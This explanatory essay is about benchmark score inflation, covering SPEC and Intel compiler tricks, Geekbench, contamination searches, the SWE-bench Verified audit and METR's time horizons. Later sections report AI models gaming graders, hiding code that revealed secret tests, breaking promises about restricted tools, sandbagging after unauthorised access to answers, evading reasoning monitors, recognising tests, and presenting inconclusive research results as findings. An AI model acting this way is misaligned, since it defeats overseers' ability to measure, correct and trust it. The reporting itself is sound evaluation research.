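ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* showed the optimization's effect on scores by comparing a marked result with one for a newer Xeon, which had nearly the same core design, a higher clock speed and a later compiler without the optimization. The newer machine was faster on nine programs but slower on xalancbmk. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect because the two servers came from different manufacturers, but differences between the servers are unlikely to explain why just one program in ten slowed down.

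Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's decision and was focused on performance in real workloads. It did not dispute the ruling in that statement, which is some evidence that SPEC was right. Outsiders can't easily judge, because SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation or explain how anyone discovered it. Intel had removed the optimization from version 2023.2.3 of the compiler before the note appeared, and ServeTheHome suspected that somebody had found and discussed the problem well before then.

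An inflation of 4% to 9% is small beside libquantum's 52%, but it could reverse the order of two close competitors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found no AMD machines among the marked results, as expected, since companies are unlikely to use Intel's compiler for AMD's chips. A buyer who compared the two companies' chips was therefore more likely to be misled than one who compared two Intel machines with the same compiler. The inflation made Intel's chips look better against AMD's, but it made Intel's progress between generations look smaller than it was, because the older Xeon's score was inflated and the newer one's was not.

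### Geekbench and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool

Geekbench 6, made by Primate Labs, is a processor benchmark that people run on their own computers. They can upload the results to a public website, the Geekbench Browser. In March 2026, Intel released a Binary Optimization Tool for some of its newest processors. Unlike a compiler, it changes the instructions of a finished program on the user's machine.

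At first, the tool supported only twelve games and Geekbench, which Intel labelled "Proof of Concept". Primate Labs warned that the tool raised some of the benchmark's individual scores by up to 40% and the overall score by up to 8%. Primate Labs could not detect whether someone had switched the tool on, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 result from a processor that supported the tool. The warning cast doubt on many results from people who had never used the tool.

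Primate Labs then tested the tool on a laptop. According to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*, the tool optimized version 6.3 of Geekbench but not version 6.7. Primate Labs concluded that the tool identifies programs by a checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The new version had served as an altered copy of the benchmark, and the tool did not speed it up.

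Primate Labs also counted the instructions the processor executed during one of the benchmark's image-processing tasks. With the tool on, the total fell by 14%, while the number of vector instructions rose to 14.6 times its previous level. A vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once, so a program can do the same arithmetic with fewer instructions. Vector instructions made up at most about 6% of the original total (0.86 ÷ 14.6), so the tool had replaced a large part of the code. PC Gamer had earlier taken Intel's description to mean that the tool essentially put existing instructions in a better order.

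The compilers that matched eqntott's code could have sped up a user's program that contained the same loop, whereas the checksum in Intel's tool matches only one file. Intel reasonably wanted to limit the tool to programs it had tested thoroughly. Using a checksum also avoids the wrong answers that some compilers gave on programs resembling eqntott, but it means the tool can speed up only programs that Intel has already worked on.

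HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* gives a good defence of Intel. The tool is off by default, and users have to open an advanced menu to switch it on. Intel disclosed its effect on Geekbench in a guide for reviewers, and a program produces the same output with the tool as without it. HotHardware thought the warning a little unfair, because owners of these chips have no reason to leave the tool off, which would make the optimized speed the chip's real speed. But it accepted that few programs benefited, and thought the question depended on whether Intel kept adding more.

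Intel announced support for seven more games in *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay*, bringing the total to 19, with average gains of up to 12% across the new ones. Those gains are real for people who play the games. But Geekbench is supposed to indicate how a processor will handle software in general, and hardly any software is on the list. As a measure of general performance, the 8% is still inflation, although Intel had been open about it. Such gains would not inflate a score meant to measure only speed in supported games.

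In April, Primate Labs released Geekbench 6.7, which detects whether the tool is on (Primate Labs, 2026). If it is, the Geekbench Browser marks the result as invalid. Scores from 6.7 are otherwise comparable with those from versions 6.3 to 6.6, so Primate Labs removed the distortion without starting a new series of scores. Results from the older versions on supported processors keep the general warning, because those versions can't detect the tool.

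### Searching for test questions in training data

AI developers can check whether a model was trained on a benchmark by searching its training data. A simple program splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks for exact matches. Some benchmark creators make the search easier by including a canary string, a long random code that should appear nowhere else. A document that contains the code probably also contains part of the benchmark, so developers can remove that document.

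Such a search can easily miss test material. Suppose a test question reads, "Liam has 12 boxes with 8 pencils in each box. How many pencils does he have in total?" A website might word the same problem as "There are eight pencils in each of Liam's dozen boxes; find the total." The two versions share no long run of words, but a model trained on the website's version has still been trained on the test problem. The search would also miss a translation, or a forum post that discussed the solution without repeating the question. Searching for the canary string may fail too, because someone who copies the questions to another site may leave it out.

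How much a negative search should reassure anyone depends on how many leaks it would have caught. Say there is a 50% chance that a question was in the training data in some form. The search flags 40% of questions that were there and 2% of those that were not. If it doesn't flag this question, the probability that the model saw it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%.

The search has lowered the probability of contamination only from 50% to 38%. A search that caught 95% of leaks would lower it to about 5%. A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting reworded and translated questions in a sample of the data and counting how many the search finds. Without that estimate, a statement that a search found no contamination means very little.

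Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they test the model for memorized text. They might give it the first half of a test item and ask for the rest, or ask for the answer to an item identified only by its number. Exact recitation of a long, unusual text is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. Failure to recite is weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have learned to refuse such requests, or a different prompt might produce the text. The model may also have retained enough to solve the problem without being able to reproduce the text.

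Finding leaked questions doesn't establish that they inflated the score, as Mistral Large's equal results on old and new grade-school problems suggest. Comparing a model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions may not establish it either, because famous questions are the most likely to leak and may also be easier.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repair tasks, in 2024. It started with 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, had three engineers review each one, and removed those with vague descriptions or bad tests. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

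For the first, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
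| Wide tests, which check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One narrow test tries to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose but the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a task with wide tests, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one.

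OpenAI chose to inspect tasks that had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% with faults is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so the highest possible score would be 83.6% if no model could pass any of them. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the tests.

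OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points of the total score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, Django. A human programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too, so this isn't quite the same as memorizing an answer key, but the task was not supposed to supply that information.

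The two faults make each other worse. A narrow test by itself makes scores too low because it rejects correct code. Once some models have been exposed to the original fix, the test also favours models that reproduce its arbitrary names over models that only write correct code. As models solve nearly all the sound tasks, more of the remaining differences in their scores come from the faulty ones.

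OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized, and could adjust its approach after each reply. One AI judge rated how much the model revealed, and a second checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It published examples but not the percentage of tasks for which each model did this.

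The examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and produced the correct two-line fix. A good programmer might have guessed most of it from the hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The original fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the project's public code before the fix. Claude could have learned them there without seeing the benchmark or the solution.
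- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It replied with details of the description, the new pattern for checking usernames, and the exact line numbers of the change. Guesswork can't explain that.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to it in training. The evidence shows that these models had seen some tasks and that seeing them could help, but not how much of the six-point rise came from memory. Whatever that share is, the 82 faulty tasks are more than enough to obscure differences of two or three points between leading models, which is a reason not to use the benchmark to compare them.

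In the meantime, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Tasks an agent can pass without doing the work

Auditors of agent benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found some tasks that an agent could pass without doing what the task asked for. Often the grader checks only the final result. In a customer-service task where the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, the grader might check only that the customer's account hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Other tasks leave the answer in a file that the agent can read, or let the agent change the program that grades its work.

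Evaluators can easily find the first kind of loophole by running an agent that submits nothing. If it passes 30 of 200 tasks, a score of 15% on that benchmark is no evidence of ability. To find the other loopholes, they can have an agent attack the grader. A successful attack shows that the benchmark can be exploited, but evaluators have to read the transcripts to learn whether any published score came from exploiting it.

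Transcripts sometimes contain plain evidence of cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

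### Models that work for the grader

A transcript records what a model did and often some of its reasoning, but it may not show why the model behaved well. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Both kinds of model produce the same transcripts as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

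The researchers separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took one model and made two copies:

1. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained the second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped.
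3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style. If the first copy uses it much more often, the model is siding with the grader.

The researchers set two authorities against each other because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users would like it too. In early trials with only one authority, this happened so often that the researchers couldn't tell whose preferences a model was following. They put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model may recognise a claim in its prompt as part of a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

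They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. In documents where users and developers conflicted, the difference changed comparatively little over the run, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

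In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who saw the late version keep 91% of its promises might have called it honest, but the same model with the opposite belief kept 13%. It broke the other 87%, which was close to the rate before any document training, so breaking the promise seems to have been its normal behaviour in this test.

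To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. It also found a much larger preference for the grader in a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

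The o3 versions had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the models that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. The documents about the grader may have been more persuasive than those about other authorities for some unrelated reason, but that difference would have to grow during training to explain why later versions responded more.

### What transcripts leave out

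In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without mentioning the grader. An inspector who searched only for reasoning about the grader would have missed these transcripts.

Højmark and colleagues also collect findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that examined the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that does this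 could also evade the search for outliers, since it keeps its score within the normal range.

Leading models also appear to be getting better at recognising tests. In November 2026, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

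A model that recognises when it is being tested can look better behaved than it is. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will find cheating in 5% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, the evaluator will find cheating in only 1%, even though the new version cheats as often as the old one in ordinary use.

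GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That could be right, but it depends on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Counting its remarks about being tested doesn't show this, because a model might notice a test and carry on as usual. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI itself had cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the earlier model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should take its awareness of evaluation into account.

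Primate Labs could trust its count of Geekbench's instructions, but a model's transcript is harder to trust because the model under inspection writes it. Looking at the model's internal activity avoids some of this difficulty, but it yields a statistical pattern that someone has to interpret.

An experiment can strengthen the interpretation. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the pattern was affecting what the model did. An evaluator could also suppress a pattern for "this is a test" and see whether the model starts to cheat. This requires access to the model's weights, which only the developer has for most leading models.

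## Comparison of scores with real work

Inspection can reveal how someone obtained a score, but not how well the score predicts performance on a user's own work. The most direct way to find out is to measure performance on that work and compare it with the score. People seldom do this, because real work takes longer to run than a benchmark and is harder to mark.

### Intel's iCOMP 2.0

In July 1996, Intel revised iCOMP, its index for PC buyers who might otherwise compare chips by clock speed. The new version rated a 120 MHz Pentium at 100 and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro at 220, which implied that the Pentium Pro was 120% faster. But Gwennap's *Intel Updates Its iCOMP* reports that the Pentium Pro was only 55% faster in Intel's own tests of 32-bit applications under Windows 95.

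The index was a weighted geometric mean of five 32-bit benchmark programs. The Pentium Pro was fast on 32-bit code but relatively slow on the 16-bit code of older PC software. Windows 95 still contained a lot of 16-bit code, so system code that the index did not measure could slow even a 32-bit application.

Intel had also recompiled one of the five benchmarks, SPECint95, for the new chip. Gwennap estimated that this gave the Pentium Pro a 13% advantage on that benchmark, which most owners would not get until they bought new software. SPECint95 had a weight of 20%, so recompiling it raised the index by only about 2.5% (1.13^0.20), which explains little of the gap.

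Intel replied that the index reflected the purely 32-bit software that would become common in two to three years. That was reasonable to measure, since people keep a PC for several years. But even if Intel's forecast was right, the index overstated the gain for a buyer who did the same amount of work in each of four years and whose software changed halfway through. If the Pentium Pro was 55% faster before the change and 120% faster after it, it was about 82% faster over the whole period. Microsoft's home versions of Windows kept some 16-bit code until Windows XP in 2001, though businesses could use the 32-bit Windows NT much earlier.

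A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts an outcome measured separately, often later. A score can predict which system will do better without predicting by how much. For example, iCOMP 2.0 correctly put the Pentium Pro ahead but overestimated the chip's relative speed by 42% (2.20 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 1.42).

The index was probably more accurate for ordinary Pentiums. Gwennap found that the five benchmarks agreed closely on those chips and diverged only for the Pentium Pro. A 200 MHz Pentium had a rating of 142. If it was 42% faster than the 120 MHz chip in applications, as this implies, the Pentium Pro was only about 9% faster than a Pentium at the same clock speed (1.55 ÷ 1.42), whereas the index implied 55% (220 ÷ 142). Trusting the index was therefore riskiest for buyers deciding whether to pay extra for the Pentium Pro.

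### Code that maintainers would accept

An AI coding benchmark usually counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer also has to decide whether to merge the change into the project's code. METR compared the two standards in 2025 and again in 2026.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports how AI agents from early 2025 performed on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers graded the agents' code with the original programmers' tests and then reviewed it by hand. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because it lacked adequate tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

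In the larger 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, as The Decoder reports. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR set a baseline for the AI results by having them also review changes written by people. If maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of an agent's, for example, the agent's adjusted rate is 50%. The finding that about half of the passing changes were unacceptable already includes this adjustment.

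The reasons for rejection matter. Some changes were badly written, while others broke unrelated code or failed to do the main job. A reader who only wants working code can ignore a complaint about style, but the other failures mean that the score was too high even by that reader's standard. (Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests also reject correct code, so its errors run in both directions.)

METR gave the agents no chance to revise their code, so it didn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Suppose maintainers reject 50 of 100 changes, and the agent can repair 30 of the rejected ones after one round of comments. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the maintainers must explain what was wrong with 50 changes. A study of usefulness would need to count the time they spend doing this.

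A constant proportional gap does not affect every use of the score. If maintainers always accept half of the passing changes, a rise in the benchmark score from 40% to 80% corresponds to a rise in accepted work from 20% to 40%. The score overstates the gain in percentage points, but both rates double and the models are ranked correctly. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automatic score, though this result was weaker. Such a trend would be more serious than a constant gap.

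A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched it on October 27, 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

That figure is lower than leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference does not measure inflation, because both the tasks and the grading standard differ. Isolating the effect of the standard requires grading the same changes both ways, as METR did. FrontierCode's scores could also become inflated if developers learned what its graders reward. Cognition could check for this by regularly asking independent maintainers to review a sample of passing and failing changes.

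### Randomized trials

Even acceptable AI-written code may not save developers time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster.

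In METR's other tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of the tasks that took people an hour. Many tasks in the trial took about that long. METR (2025) suggested that automatic scoring partly explained the apparent conflict between the tests and the trial, since code that passes tests may still need a lot of repair.

A simple calculation shows how a fairly capable agent can slow someone down. Let T be the time a developer needs to do a task alone, c the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work, and p the chance that the work is usable. If the developer has to start again after a failure, the average time with AI is

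c + (1 − p)T.

Using the agent saves time on average only if p is greater than c/T. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes alone (T), and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 (c). If the agent passes the tests half the time and half of its passing code is usable, p is 0.25 and the average time rises to 65 minutes. If p rises to 0.5, the average falls to 50 minutes. A moderate gain in ability can therefore turn a loss of time into a saving, which is one reason not to apply the 19% figure to current tools.

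The result also depended on the developers' experience. A developer who knows a project well has a small T, and one who has little practice with AI may have a large c. The same model might have saved time for newcomers to those projects.

METR tried to update the trial and described the difficulties in February 2026. By then, it thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do some of their tasks without AI. Recruiting such developers gets harder as AI becomes more useful. Others held back tasks for which they particularly wanted to use AI, which can make the measured saving too small. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%, but if developers hold back 20 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial finds a saving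 of only 12.5%.

### A sepsis warning system

A well-known failure in medicine involved a tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, that was meant to warn doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals.

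One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, a prescription was a strong sign of sepsis. But a hospital needs the warning before a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.

New test items from the same kind of records would not have revealed this fault, because they would have contained the same clue. To find it, someone had to compare the warnings with what doctors knew at the time. Epic's tool was a statistical model that predates today's AI systems, so its error rate does not show how well they perform in medicine. However, a current system could have the same fault if its test cases include information that users would not have.

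### Gains that carried over

Some evidence from real work suggests that the rise in benchmark scores reflects gains in ability. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without human intervention, tasks assigned by its own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
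|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This is good evidence that the gains weren't limited to benchmarks, because the researchers chose the tasks for their own purposes and wanted the results.

But the researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of clearly described tasks and 10% of vague ones. If the share of clear tasks goes from 30% to 70%, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 45% with no improvement in the agents. That rise is almost as large as the one OpenAI found for the shorter tasks. The tasks may instead have become harder, in which case the figures would understate the improvement. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex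 tasks. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its newer agents a sample of the March tasks.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes another encouraging case, in which an agent was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one manual intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. One success can't establish how often agents would manage this, but it shows that an agent could get through a long process that no benchmark designer had simplified.

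### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put benchmark results into a unit that means something outside the benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, tested models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

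chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 27 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds at 75% of 9-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. The hours describe the person's work, and the model may finish much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that it needed new tasks to measure this because most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

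The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possibility that remains untested.

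Statistical choices also affect horizon estimates more when a model solves nearly all the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older models.

Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This may have exaggerated progress among early models, but it can't explain the recent growth, because the leading models moved past 30-minute tasks long ago.

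### Time horizons at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared horizons using a stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends.

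Those ratios are less certain than they look, because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. But OpenAI's success rates also suggest a difference in the same direction. The table below shows METR's curve fitted to those rates, assuming a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
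|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, both lengths would have grown almost fourfold. The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly, and the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. The 80% horizon grew less because β fell from about 1.0 to 0.66, which means agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. These figures are rough because each curve is based on only two points and most of the results lie outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's agents could have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable.

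Some of the unreliability may come from the tasks. If 15% of the tasks that people delegate are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, which makes sense for measuring how capable a model is, but a manager deciding how much work to delegate has to allow for them.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

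Most AI benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Choosing a research question or judging an argument is more open-ended. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that AI had progressed rapidly on verifiable tasks but that there was a "growing chasm" between its performance on those and on open-ended ones.

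There is good reason to expect such a gap, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can reward correct answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

Kapoor and colleagues cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment using the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and access to computers and the web. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original paper's authors then reviewed it. Because the original findings were not yet public, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them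 in training.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented inconclusive results as real findings. Dozens of rounds of AI review produced no recommendation to accept, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

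The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This could have lowered the marks, but it doesn't explain why both papers broke basic submission rules. A more serious limitation is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on theirs, so lack of time might explain some of the failure. But the agents finished early and spent less than half of their credit, which suggests that a longer deadline alone would not have been enough for them to succeed.

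METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models' evaluation designs had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, so they were presumably passable but not yet worth using.

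METR's results are strong evidence of rapid progress on verifiable tasks. They are also some evidence of progress on open-ended tasks, but they don't include a comparable doubling time for those. Kirgis and colleagues provide good evidence of a large gap in mid-2026, but they tested models at only one point in time, so their experiment can't show that the gap was growing.

Whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing may depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 27 hours on verifiable tasks and from 10 minutes to 9 hours on open-ended ones, the difference grows from 50 minutes to 18 hours, but the ratio falls from six to three.

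Repeating the experiment with successive models would help, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The work is slow because each paper takes an expert days to review, and developers may replace a model before the results come out. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model whose results are published nine months after its release has a horizon less than a fifth as long as that of the newest models. Each round also needs new unpublished papers and, as with any renewed test, an older model must be tested on them for comparison.

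## The rules SPEC wrote, and their counterparts in AI evaluation

Comparing scores with real work takes months, and by then many buyers have already acted on the scores. A benchmark's publisher can also try to prevent inflated scores by restricting how companies run the test and what they publish. SPEC has done this since the early 1990s, and it wrote many of its rules in response to complaints about things vendors had done.

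### Eighteen settings for one program

By late 1993, tuning for SPEC's 1992 suites had become extreme. One vendor set 18 compiler options for a single floating-point program, and every recent submission used a different combination of options for each of the 20 programs. Mashey compared the practice to testing an ordinary car with a professional driver, a closed track and rocket fuel. Most customers used only their compiler's general optimizations, so they were unlikely to reach the published speeds.

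Tech Monitor reported that SPEC responded by adopting parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal. Vendors could still publish heavily tuned results, now called peak, but they had to publish a more restricted baseline result beside them. SPEC describes the new rules as an attempt to stop vendors applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" to a benchmark meant to be generally applicable.

SPEC (1995) went further in the rules for its 1995 suites, making the base result mandatory and the peak result optional. Base results had to use the same compiler settings, in the same order, for every program. SPEC acknowledged that it couldn't match how everybody compiles software, since some people experiment with many settings while others use whatever the compiler's maker suggests, so it chose one reference point for each group.

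Several of today's rules correspond closely to the complaints of 1993.

| Practice in 1993 | Rule for CPU 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different settings for every program | In base, programs in the same suite and language must share their settings, apart from approved ones that a program needs in order to work |
| Settings that name particular routines for special treatment | No setting may contain the name of a benchmark's source file, variable or routine |
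| Settings that let the compiler assume things about a program that may be false | Not allowed in base, except for the assumption that the program follows the language standard |
| Converting a program's numbers to a larger format that the chip handles faster | Settings may not change the size of a data type, with a few exceptions |

SPEC also prohibits feedback-directed optimization in base results. With this technique, a tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data, records which paths it takes, and recompiles it to favour those paths. Testers may use it for peak results, but only with the training data that SPEC supplies. All these restrictions were already in the CPU 2017 rules.

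### What the gap between peak and base measures

Dividing a machine's peak score by its base score shows how much it gained from settings chosen for each program. Suppose a suite of ten programs has a base score of 40 and a peak score of 46, a gain of 15%. Every program may have gained 15%, or one may have become about four times as fast (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05) while the others stayed the same. A reader can tell which happened only from the scores of the individual programs.

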